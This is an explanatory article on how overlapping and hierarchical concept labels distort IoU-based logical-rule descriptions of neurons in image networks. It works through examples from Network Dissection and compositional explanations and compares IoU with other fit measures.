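# How overlap and hierarchy among concepts distort rule-based descriptions of neurons

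## How logical rules for neurons are found, and how concepts can be related

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a number, its activation. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what a neuron responds to. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside such networks, therefore includes attempts to describe single neurons in everyday words. The simplest descriptions are single labels, such as "dog", and richer ones are logical rules that join several labels with AND, OR and NOT. Researchers choose a rule because the places where it holds in a set of labelled images match the places where the neuron's activation is high. But the labels are seldom independent. Dogs are animals, wheels sit on cars and kitchens contain sinks, and such relations affect both which rule matches best and what a reader can conclude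 from it.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described one neuron of a scene-recognising network by the rule "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For this rule to be accurate, the neuron would have to respond to water itself, not to the rocks or reeds that often lie beside water in photographs. "River" would have to add something that "water" leaves out, which seems odd, since rivers are made of water. And blueness itself would have to keep the neuron from responding, rather than open sea or something else that tends to be blue. The way researchers measure the match between the pixels where the neuron responds and the pixels that fit the rule means that a good match does not by itself establish any of this.

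### From labelled pixels to a single label

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measurement and applied it to convolutional networks, then the standard networks for processing images. A neuron in such a network is a filter that slides over the whole image, so its output is a grid of activations instead of one number. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) explains that some researchers call this grid a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, but most work on neuron descriptions treats the whole channel as one neuron.

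1. Take a probing dataset: a collection of labelled images that serves only to find out what neurons respond to. All the pixels that carry one label, say "dog", make up the concept mask of that label.
2. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position. This needs no further training.
3. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed, counting all positions in all images together.
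4. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the neuron mask.
5. Compare the neuron mask with every concept mask in turn and keep the label that matches best.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU. If N is the neuron mask and C a concept mask, then

IoU(N, C) = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|,

where the bars count pixels over the whole dataset. Suppose that the neuron mask has 100 pixels, the "dog" mask has 400, and they share 80. The union has 420 pixels and the IoU is 0.19, although four-fifths of the neuron's firing falls on dogs. Two identical masks score 1 and two masks without a common pixel score 0. In between, size sets a ceiling, because the IoU can never exceed the size of the smaller mask divided by the size of the larger one. A neuron mask holds roughly 0.5% of all positions, so a label that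 covers 5% of the pixels cannot score much above 0.1, however faithfully the neuron keeps to it. That is one reason why scores in this field look low. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector of a concept once the IoU passes 0.04, and they report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Two experiments suggest that the labels describe something real about the neurons. In one, Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with random mixtures of the same neurons. The mixtures held the same information, but 80% fewer distinct concepts matched any of them. In the other, human raters looked at the image patches that most activated a neuron and judged whether a label described them. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the last convolutional layer, compared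 with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

People labelled one neuron "windows", while the procedure returned the texture "chequered". They labelled another "horizontal lines", while the procedure returned "crosswalk". A façade full of windows is chequered and a crosswalk is a set of stripes, so in each case both answers pick out many of the same pixels. The procedure also cannot return an answer outside its vocabulary. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, that a neuron that matches an ordinary concept will score badly if nobody has labelled that concept.

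### From single labels to rules

Mu and Andreas kept the masks and the score but enlarged the set of possible descriptions. Each label is either true or false of a pixel, so labels can be combined with logical operators. "Water OR river" is true wherever either label is true, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels. The result is another mask, so the IoU applies unchanged.

Finding the best rule is difficult because there are so many candidates. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for counting them. With the 1,105 labels that Mu and Andreas used, and three ways to attach each further label (AND, OR, AND NOT), the formula gives about 12 billion rules of exactly three labels, some of them rearrangements of each other. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps only a short list of rules at each stage.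 The search starts from the best single labels. In each round, it attaches every label in the vocabulary to each rule on the list in each of the three ways, scores the roughly 33,000 results and keeps the best ten. The rounds continue until the rules reach a maximum length. For example, the water neuron's rule can grow from "water" to "water OR river" and then to the full formula. The search can miss the best rule because it keeps so few candidates in each round.

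Mu and Andreas applied this method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. With one label per neuron, as in Network Dissection, the mean IoU was 0.059. With rules of up to ten labels, it rose 68% to 0.099, and even longer rules added little. Using several labels could also correct a misleading single label, as with a "bullring" neuron that turned out to respond to sports fields in general.

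Some of this gain in IoU is guaranteed, and so is not evidence of insight, because every single label is also a rule of at most ten labels and the best score cannot fall when longer rules are added. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. They recommend reading it beside other measures, such as the share of the neuron's firing that the rule covers. Mu and Andreas also found that longer rules were more often unique to one neuron. With one label per neuron, only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single neuron, and "pool table" alone described fifteen. With three labels, 97% of the rules were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation. It may be, but with billions of rules to choose from, two neurons that behave almost alike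 can easily end up with different ones.

Some evidence about the water neuron comes from editing an image rather than from masks. Mu and Andreas found that a neuron that fires for non-blue water contributes strongly when the network recognises a "swimming hole". When they made the water blue in a picture of one, the prediction changed to "grotto", in this network and in several others. So colour affects these networks' predictions, roughly as "AND NOT blue" would suggest. The edit did not test the rest of the rule, and Mu and Andreas caution against treating such rules as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

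Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The mask was a set of sentence pairs rather than pixels, and the labels recorded, for instance, whether a given word occurred in the second sentence.

Later work has replaced most components of both procedures. Feucht and Bau describe a version of Network Dissection with a threshold at the top 1%, in which a second network supplies the labels. La Rosa and colleagues divide a neuron's activations into several ranges and find a rule for each, arguing that the highest activations give only a partial view. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user enter any list of concepts and use a segmentation model to draw the masks. Despite these changes, the objective is still to find the rule with the highest IoU.

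### What the labels are

Most of this work relies on Broden, a probing dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Its labels come in six types.

| Type | Labels | Average number of images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | a region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | a region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | a region |
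| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | a set of pixels |

The counts add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 labels, probably because some words belong to more than one type. Continental's *BrodenHandle*, which documents a program that reads Broden files, confirms that this is possible. MIT CSAIL's results page *76/384 units covering 30 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists "river" as an object, "ball pit" as a scene and "head" as a part. Its results page *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists "car" as an object, "wheel" as a part and "highway" as a scene. Mu and Andreas used only the scene, object, part and colour labels.

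A pixel usually has at most one label of each type. Continental explains that a Broden mask for objects stores one number per pixel, identifying one object. The same holds for parts, materials and colours. But an image can have several textures, and the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released also allows several labels of one type at the same pixel. Labels of different types commonly overlap. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". If the image has a scene label, every pixel carries that label too.

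The effect of the logical operators depends on this layout. Where no pixel has two labels, as in the street-scene dataset Cityscapes with its 25 disjoint concepts, "A AND B" is always empty and "A AND NOT B" is just A. In Broden, AND and NOT therefore matter almost only for pixels that carry labels of different types. "AND NOT blue" can narrow down "water OR river" because pixels labelled as water can also have a colour label. If "water" and "river" are both object labels, a pixel that annotators marked as river is not marked as water, so the rule needs the OR, which might otherwise seem redundant, to include both.

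The newer masks follow the same pattern. In La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method, the user sorts concepts into sets, such as one for objects and one for colours, and the segmentation model gives each pixel one concept from each set.

### Four relations and one score

The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. A concept mask is that extension as recorded in one dataset. For example, the extension of "dog" includes every dog, while the "dog" mask includes only the pixels labelled as dog. Two extensions can overlap for different reasons, four of which matter for neuron descriptions.

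Subsumption is the relation between a category and its subcategory. For example, every dog is an animal by definition. The part-whole relation holds between a wheel and a car. A pixel on a car's wheel is also a pixel of the car, even though a wheel is not a kind of car. A scene can contain an object, as a kitchen contains a sink. The label "kitchen" covers the whole picture, including the sink's pixels. Two concepts can also coincide in a dataset by chance. If every bus in it happens to be red, all "bus" pixels are "red" pixels.

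Now suppose a small mask of 40 pixels lies wholly inside a large mask of 100. A neuron fires on 60 pixels, of which 35 lie in the small mask, 15 lie in the large mask but outside the small one, and 10 lie outside both. The small label scores 35/65, or 0.54. The large label scores 50/110, or 0.45. The rule "large AND NOT small" scores 15/105, or 0.14. These scores don't depend on what the masks stand for, so they are the same in every row of the following table, even though the rule means something different in each row.

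| Relation | Small label | Large label | "Large AND NOT small" picks out | Does the nesting hold in new images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | dog | animal | all the other animals | always |
| Part-whole | wheel | car | cars without their wheels | only where the wheel belongs to a car |
| Scene containing object | sink | kitchen | the rest of the picture | no: bathrooms have sinks too |
| Chance co-occurrence | bus | red | red things other than buses | only by luck |

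The point holds for rules of any length. AND, OR and NOT combine the masks of a rule's labels pixel by pixel, and the IoU then compares the resulting mask with the neuron mask by counting pixels. Replacing a label with another that has the same mask therefore leaves the score of every rule containing it unchanged. Because the score depends only on the neuron mask and on which pixels are recorded under each label, it does not reflect whether one label lies inside another by definition, because of anatomy, because of how people furnish kitchens, or by accident. The distortions that overlap and hierarchy cause in rule-based descriptions all arise because readers take a rule as a statement about concepts, although the search selected it by comparing sets of pixels.

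Labelling can make a category and its subcategory look mutually exclusive, even though this relation is the only one in the table that always holds in the world. Every dog is an animal, but if "dog" and "animal" are both object labels and each pixel carries only one of them, their masks do not overlap. Part-whole pairs and scenes with their objects are not affected, because their labels belong to different types.

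A larger and more varied collection of images removes many accidental nestings. One blue bus shows that "bus" is not nested within "red", and a few bathrooms show the same for "sink" and "kitchen". The masks also hold information that the IoU discards, such as whether a label always fills the whole image, which probably means it is a scene. But no number of images can distinguish a nesting that holds by definition from one that merely has no exceptions so far, so someone has to supply the relation from outside the data.

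## Categories and subcategories: when the broad label wins or loses

Suppose a vocabulary contains both "dog" and "animal", and every pixel labelled as dog also counts as animal. The dog mask then lies inside the animal mask, and the search keeps the label with the higher IoU.

Let I be the number of pixels that the neuron mask shares with the narrower label, and U the number of pixels in their union. The narrower label scores I/U. The broader label adds the rest of the category: a pixels where the neuron fires and b pixels where it does not. The a pixels enlarge the intersection but not the union, which already contains the whole neuron mask. The b pixels enlarge only the union. The broader label therefore scores (I + a)/(U + b), and this is higher than I/U exactly when

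a/b > I/U.

"Animal" scores higher than "dog" when the ratio of hits to misses among the other animals exceeds the IoU of "dog". IoU scores are usually low, so "animal" can win even if the neuron responds less readily to other animals than to dogs.

"Animal" can outscore "dog" even when a neuron responds to dogs four times as readily as to other animals. In this example, the neuron's mask covers 4,000 pixels. Dogs cover 1,000 pixels and the neuron fires on 200 of them (20%), so "dog" scores 200/4,800, or 0.042. Other animals cover 3,000 pixels and the neuron fires on 150 of them (5%). Including them adds 150 pixels to the intersection and 2,850 to the union, so a/b is 150/2,850, or 0.053. Because this is more than 0.042, "animal" scores higher than "dog", at 350/7,650, or 0.046. The two labels would tie if the neuron fired on 120 of the other animals' pixels, or 4%.

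The label "animal" is partly right here. If the neuron mask holds the top 0.5% of activations, the dataset has 800,000 pixels, and the neuron fires on about 0.46% of those that show no animal. It fires about eleven times as often on animals other than dogs. But the label hides that the neuron fires even more often on dogs. Someone who reads "animal" will expect the neuron to fire as often on horses as on dogs. A rule can't express this difference of degree, because each pixel either fits the rule or does not.

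The broad label is much harder to justify when the narrow one already fits well. It scores higher only if the neuron fires on more than s/(1 + s) of the pixels that the broad label adds, where s is the narrow label's IoU. This threshold is about 40% at an IoU of 0.67, but only 5.6% at 0.059, the mean that Mu and Andreas found for single labels.

### Loosely related labels are cheap to add

The same calculation holds for any label added to a rule with OR, because it doesn't depend on dogs being animals. Here a and b count only the pixels that the new label adds. When a rule scores 0.05, adding a label raises its score if the neuron fires on more than 4.8% of those pixels.

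The threshold is still about ten times the neuron's average rate of 0.5%, so a label picked at random will usually fail. But the search tries all 1,105 labels and keeps the ones that help most, and some labels cover so few images that a handful of them can be enough to put the label over the threshold.

Mu and Andreas list the first forty neurons in their network without selection, and several of the rules look like results of this effect. The best single label for one neuron is "badlands", with an IoU of 0.047, and the best three-label rule is "badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine", with 0.072. Another neuron goes from "beach" (0.019) to "beach OR tent OR caravan" (0.029). Slot machines may well matter to the first neuron, but their place in the rule shows only that the neuron fires on more than roughly 4.5% of the pixels they add. It could be inactive on most of those pixels.

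The same reasoning applies to AND NOT with the inequality reversed. Removing a hits and b misses from a rule raises its IoU exactly when a/b is less than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, excluding a label therefore helps if the neuron fires on less than 4.8% of the removed pixels. "AND NOT cat" can enter a rule even if the neuron fires on cats several times more often than on an average pixel. The term means that including cats would lower the IoU, but cats may still activate the neuron.

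### A low ceiling for broad labels

So far the low scores have helped broad labels, but the size ceiling on the IoU works against them. The IoU cannot exceed the smaller mask's size divided by the larger's. A concept that covers 10% of all pixels can therefore score at most 0.05 against a neuron mask that covers 0.5%. A label that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the cut-off of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues use for calling such a neuron a detector.

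A neuron that fires only on animals can still be labeled "dog". In this example, the neuron's mask again has 4,000 of 800,000 pixels, and animals cover 80,000. "Animal" accounts for all of the neuron's firing and scores 0.05, the highest value it can reach with a mask of this size. Dogs cover 8,000 of the animal pixels, and the neuron fires on 640 of them, or 8%, compared with 4.7% for the other animals. "Dog" scores 640/11,360, or 0.056, so the search chooses it, even though the neuron has only a mild preference for dogs and 84% of its firing falls on other animals.

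The neuron in the earlier example preferred dogs four to one and was labeled "animal", while this one prefers them by less than two to one and is labeled "dog". The a/b condition covers both cases, and the sizes of the masks determine which label wins. The winning label alone therefore doesn't show how general a neuron is.

A neuron that Mu and Andreas describe as responding to red things seems to show the same effect. Its best single label is "red", at 0.045. With three labels, the search replaces "red" with "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", at 0.058. The ten-label rule, which also omits "red", reaches 0.069 by adding throne rooms, telephone booths, buses and other places and things. "Red" probably covers far more pixels than this neuron fires on, which would lower the label's score. The listed labels cover less, and the search can keep adding labels as long as each one raises the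 score.

The ceiling also depends on the neuron mask, so scores from masks of different sizes are hard to compare. When La Rosa and Gilpin divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and used human-drawn concept masks, the mean IoU of the rules fell from 0.219 for the lowest range to 0.070 for the highest. High activations are usually rarer, which lowers their ceiling and probably explains part of the fall. A lower IoU also makes a rule easier to broaden. For the highest range, an extra label raises the IoU once the neuron fires on 6.5% of the label's pixels, compared with 18% for the lowest.

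### When the parent category has no label

A broad label can be compared with narrower ones only if the vocabulary includes it. Neuron 106 in Mu and Andreas's network is an example. The label "bullring" has an IoU of 0.05, a rule of three labels reaches 0.12, and a rule of ten reaches 0.17. The ten-label rule accepts bullrings, pitches, batter's boxes, baseball fields, baseball stadiums, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and it excludes football fields and railings.

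Eight of the ten places in the rule hold a list that substitutes for the missing label "sports field". Part of the rise from 0.05 to 0.17 therefore comes from spelling out that one label, though it could be mistaken for the discovery of a complicated behaviour. A parent label would also include all its members at once. In a list, each member has to raise the score by itself, so kinds of sports ground that the neuron responds to weakly will tend to be left out, and the length limit excludes others.

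Mu and Andreas interpret the rule to mean that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The score supports only a weaker claim about football fields. Since the exclusion raised the IoU to no more than 0.17, the neuron must fire on less than about 14.5% of the pixels that "AND NOT football field" removes. Its firing rate on those pixels could be anywhere from zero to almost thirty times its average.

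Sometimes the vocabulary includes a general label, but its mask leaves out the specific cases. The best three-label rule for one neuron is "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", which scores 0.127 and which Mu and Andreas summarise as fields of plants. "Cultivated field" is also in the vocabulary and appears in another neuron's rule. If annotators gave each image only one scene label, a picture of a vineyard would not count as a cultivated field, so the general label could be added to the three specific ones but could not replace them. Bau and colleagues also deliberately left some general words out of Broden. When they merged labels from different collections, they blocked 29 synonyms that they considered overly general, such as "machine" for "car".

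To make up for missing parent categories in their language experiments, Mu and Andreas used an operator called NEIGHBORS. It replaces a word with the five words closest to it in a standard set of word vectors, joined by OR. One neuron's rule begins with the neighbours of "couch" and continues with "inside", "home" and "indoors". The vision experiments had no such operator.

The rule "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" has a different kind of gap. According to Mu and Andreas, this neuron detects vertical rails, which nobody labelled in Broden. Adding parent categories would repair the rule for sports grounds, but not this one. The closest category that contains cradles, buses and fire escapes is something like "man-made object", which covers so much of most pictures that the size ceiling would rule it out. The vocabulary would need a label for the visible feature that the three things share.

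La Rosa and Gilpin warn that a fixed set of labels may also hide concepts at another level of detail. In their method, the user can supply concepts at several levels and revise them after reading the first rules. The search then selects the level that aligns best with each neuron. It still measures alignment by IoU, so a richer vocabulary can add missing levels but doesn't remove either of the biases described above.

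### How many neurons respond to unrelated things?

The vocabulary also affects a much broader claim. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-label rules by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, which means that they fire for at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful neurons fell into three groups:

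- 50 had rules whose words belong together, such as several kinds of tower or bathroom fixture.
- 28 had rules whose words don't belong together but whose images do, like the neuron for vertical rails.
- 10 had rules that narrow a concept down with AND NOT, like non-blue water.

A judge who relied on the labels alone would have counted the middle group's 28 neurons as polysemantic, which would make 60 of the 128 neurons (47%) meaningful and 53% polysemantic. The classification of more than a fifth of the sample therefore depends on whether the judge relies on labels or pictures. If there had been a label for vertical rails, that neuron might have received an obviously coherent rule and moved to the first group.

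Looking at the images corrects for some missing labels, but only if the inspectors notice what the images have in common. Some of the other 40 neurons may respond to a shared feature that is missing from the vocabulary and that the inspectors overlooked. Mu and Andreas suggest that concepts missing from Broden could account for some of the behaviour they could not explain, along with noise and misclassification by the neurons. OR terms can also make a neuron look more scattered than it is, because when the vocabulary runs out of good matches, the search fills the remaining places with labels that barely pass the threshold.

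A vocabulary with eight labels for sports grounds can also cause the opposite error. It makes a coherent list easy to produce, and the list can distract from unrelated things that the same neuron responds to but the vocabulary has no label for. The 69% and 31% are therefore best read as results for this network, this vocabulary and these judges. Applying a second vocabulary to the same 128 neurons would show how much the split depends on the labels.

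### Does IoU pass a test for excess breadth or narrowness?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron and finds that IoU does well. Its opening example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that fires only on the three pets. Recall is the share of the neuron's firing that a label covers, and precision is the share of the label's pictures on which the neuron fires.

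| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, recall is perfect for both "pet" and the overly broad "animal", while precision is perfect for "pet" and for the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct concept for a neuron and randomly deletes about half of its positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They rescaled all measures to run from 0 to 1, counted only falls larger than 0.001, and recorded the share of neurons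 with such a fall.

The tests used simulated neurons that perfectly match a concept, with concepts present in anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. They also used real networks in eight settings, which covered output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors for features of birds, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. Five measures passed, meaning that they fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test, with results for the real networks averaged together.

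| Measure | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail: favours broad labels |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail: favours narrow labels |

The percentages are averages over real networks. Correlation measures how closely a neuron's activation and a label rise and fall together, and cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the means. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, equal to 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU and shares its biases. Most of the measures that failed did so on rare concepts, where inputs without the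 concept far outnumber those with it.

IoU did worse in one case than its average suggests. Deleting half the labels lowered IoU for only 57% of the output neurons in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The expected IoU always falls in this test if there is any overlap, so the other neurons must have had changes too small to count or an unlucky random deletion.

IoU can pass the Extra Labels Test and still prefer "animal" for the neuron that favours dogs. The test adds pixels at random from everything outside the concept, whereas "animal" adds only pixels of other animals. Oikarinen and colleagues show that extra labels raise the IoU when the ratio of firing to non-firing places outside the concept exceeds the current IoU, which is the a/b condition applied to a random sample. A neuron with a mask of 0.5% fires on so few of the random pixels that this ratio is about 0.005, so the extra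 labels lower any score above that.

In the first worked example, doubling the "dog" mask with random pixels would lower the IoU from 0.042 to about 0.035, so the neuron passes. Adding 3,000 random pixels would lower the IoU to about 0.028, but adding the 3,000 pixels that show other animals raises it to 0.046. Real categories contain things that look alike, and a neuron that fires on one member tends to fire on the others more than by chance. Random labels lack that resemblance. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure, and the dog neuron is a case where it isn't sufficient.

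They repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Replacing a class with its smallest parent category lowered the IoU for 99.8% of neurons, and replacing a parent with its largest subcategory lowered it for 91.6%. They conclude that random labels are a good model of real ones. But they tested output neurons of an image classifier, which were trained to fire for one class and not for its siblings. Such neurons have high IoU scores and low a/b, so they are the least likely to show the problem.

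Oikarinen and colleagues had no independent answer to test against for hidden neurons. They defined a hidden neuron's correct concept as the label with the highest IoU, so if "animal" scores highest for the dog neuron, "animal" counts as correct. Testing IoU on hidden neurons with real parent categories from the same vocabulary would not help, since a parent with a higher score would already have been chosen.

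Another of their experiments measures the effect of nested labels more directly. They scored every pairing of a label with one of an image classifier's 1,000 output neurons, then summarised how reliably each metric ranked the correct pairs highest, with 1 as a perfect result. IoU and recall both scored 0.999. When they added parent categories as labels, along with 400 neurons constructed to represent them, IoU dropped to 0.876 and recall to 0.083, while correlation scored 0.940. A vocabulary with several levels therefore makes IoU noticeably less dependable, even for neurons with a known and clear-cut function.

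### Other measures choose other levels

Correlation was also the best measure on average across all ten settings of that experiment, and it gives different results for the two imaginary neurons from earlier in this section. The scores below are computed on the same masks.

| Neuron | IoU of "dog" | IoU of "animal" | Correlation with "dog" | Correlation with "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dogs four to one | 0.042 | **0.046** | **0.098** | 0.083 |
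| Fires only on animals, with a mild preference for dogs | **0.056** | 0.050 | 0.107 | **0.213** |

In both cases, correlation selects the label that most people would probably consider the better description, because of how it treats size. Once a label is much larger than the neuron mask, making it ten times larger with the same hits divides the IoU by about ten but the correlation by only about three. These two made-up neurons show that the winning level can depend on the measure even when the neuron stays the same, but they don't establish that correlation gets the level right in general.

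In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), Bykov, Kopf and colleagues encountered this problem when they used AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. They worked with whole images instead of pixels and added 473 parent categories from WordNet to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On its own, AUC generally favoured a single narrow class. This agrees with tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which the same measure, called "inverse AUC", fell for only 53% of neurons when half the labels were missing.

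Bykov and colleagues' remedy is a minimum size for the concept, which the user sets. For one neuron of a ResNet-18, raising the minimum changed the description in steps:

| Share of images that fit the rule | Rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.96 |
| 0.7% | recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.92 |
| 1.6% | public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 0.82 |

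All three describe the same neuron, and the user's setting determines whether the answer is a few particular vehicles or motor vehicles in general. Bykov and colleagues include a significance test in their method because small IoU scores might be due to chance. But for another neuron, descriptions at several levels of generality all passed the test. It can reject a label unrelated to the neuron, but it doesn't settle the choice between a category and its subcategory.

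### Siblings as negative examples

Testing a neuron on a label's siblings, the other members of the same parent category, is a more direct way to find out whether the label is too narrow. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) illustrate why in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* with a neuron that responds to golden retrievers. If the images without the concept show only animals other than dogs, "golden retriever" and "Pembroke" (a breed of corgi) will both score well, because the neuron doesn't respond to anything that isn't a dog. Testing the neuron on pictures of corgis distinguishes the two labels.

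In their procedure, a language model names a parent category for the proposed label and then five siblings. The model writes pairs of captions, one containing the concept but not the sibling and one containing the sibling but not the concept. An image generator turns the captions into 50 pictures of the concept and 50 of its siblings. The score is the share of all concept-sibling picture pairs in which the picture of the concept activates the neuron more. One neuron with the proposed label "NFL team merchandise" scored 0.984 against siblings such as tennis merchandise.

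Both sides have equally many pictures, so the result no longer depends on the size of a category or on the thousands of unrelated pixels that dominate an IoU. It depends on how the neuron's response to dogs compares with its response to other animals, which the a/b condition leaves out. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) also generates pictures of the proposed concept, but compares them with ordinary pictures of random concepts. This can expose a plainly wrong label, but "golden retriever" would still get a high score for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

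Siblings are less useful for detecting a label that is too broad. Hoang and colleagues' method for proposing labels described three output neurons of an image classifier as "sharks", though their classes were great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead. The siblings of "sharks" would be other kinds of fish, and a hammerhead neuron should respond weakly to those. Whether its score drops depends on how many of the generated sharks are not hammerheads. Testing whether a label is too broad would require comparing its subcategories with each other.

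The result also depends on how well the siblings are chosen. Hoang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes chose too broad a parent. For "red sedans" it tended to answer "cars" instead of "sedans of a particular colour", and siblings drawn from all cars may not show whether the colour matters. It could also pick siblings that overlap with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines". A neuron that detects lines should respond to the sides of a rectangle, so an accurate label would lose points for correct behaviour. Worked examples in the prompt reduced both kinds of error.

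## Parts, wholes and scenes

In pixel masks, a car's wheel lies inside "car" just as a dog lies inside "animal", but the two relations behave differently under AND NOT. If annotators have applied both labels throughout, "dog AND NOT animal" is empty by definition. "Car AND NOT wheel" covers the rest of the car, such as its doors and windows, and "wheel AND NOT car" covers the wheels of bicycles, buses and other objects.

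### The nesting reverses between pixels and images

Some datasets record only that a picture contains a car, not where the car is. A concept mask is then a set of images, and the inclusion between part and whole reverses. Most pictures of cars show a wheel, but many pictures of wheels show bicycles or buses, so images with cars fall mostly within images with wheels, and the part becomes the broader label. The inclusion between categories never reverses this way, since every image with a dog is also an image with an animal.

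Suppose a dataset has 40 pictures of cars, 36 of them with visible wheels, and 20 pictures of bicycles, all with visible wheels. The cars cover 100,000 pixels, of which 10,000 show wheels, and the bicycle wheels cover another 6,000. Then 63% of wheel pixels are also car pixels, but only 10% of car pixels are also wheel pixels. At the level of whole images, 90% of images with cars also have wheels, and 64% of images with wheels also have cars.

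| Rule | With pixel labels | With whole-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| car AND wheel | the wheels of cars (10,000 pixels) | pictures with both (36) |
| car OR wheel | cars, plus the wheels of other things (106,000) | pictures with either (60) |
| car AND NOT wheel | cars apart from their wheels (90,000) | pictures of cars whose wheels are hidden (4) |
| wheel AND NOT car | the wheels of other things (6,000) | pictures with wheels but no car (20) |

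"Car AND NOT wheel" means a car's bodywork in one kind of dataset and a car standing in long grass in the other, so a reader can't tell from the rule alone which is meant.

Even with pixel labels, the operators are easy to misread. In "car OR wheel", the second term adds only wheels that are not on cars, such as bicycle wheels, because "car" already covers the others. The rule therefore doesn't give wheels special weight, as it might seem to. Adding "AND NOT wheel", like any exclusion, can raise the score even if wheels activate the neuron, so it doesn't necessarily mean that wheels keep the neuron from firing.

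### Wheels, cars, and wheels on cars

An ordinary photograph of a car could activate a neuron that detects wheels, one that detects cars, and one that detects wheels only when they are on cars. Pictures of wheels without cars and pictures of cars with their wheels hidden would distinguish the three.

| Picture | Wheel detector | Car detector | Detector of wheels on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with visible wheels | fires on the wheels | fires on the whole car | fires on the wheels |
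| Bicycle | fires on the wheels | silent | silent |
| Car with hidden wheels | silent | fires on the car | silent |

In the invented dataset, a perfect wheel detector has an IoU of 1 with "wheel" and 0.63 with "car AND wheel". For a perfect detector of wheels on cars, the scores are reversed. If the dataset had no bicycles, the two rules would have the same mask and no score could distinguish the two neurons.

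Whole-image labels blur the distinction between part and whole much more than pixel labels do. For the detector of wheels on cars, "car" scores 0.1 on pixels but 0.9 on images, because nearly every picture of a car makes the neuron fire somewhere. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) note that a method that matches activations with descriptions of whole images may therefore call a licence-plate detector "car". To avoid this, they compare the activation at each position with a text label's similarity to the image at the same position.

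That remedy relies on activations appearing at the location of whatever caused them, and often they do so only roughly. The final grid of a ResNet-18 is seven by seven, so a wheel and the door above it can fall into one cell. Vision transformers, used in many newer image models, divide a picture into square patches instead. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) examined more than 26,000 patches from DINO, a transformer trained without labels, and found that patches straddling the boundary between two parts were harder to assign to either. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that some features of vision transformers are not localised at all, in which case the most active patches can be misleading.

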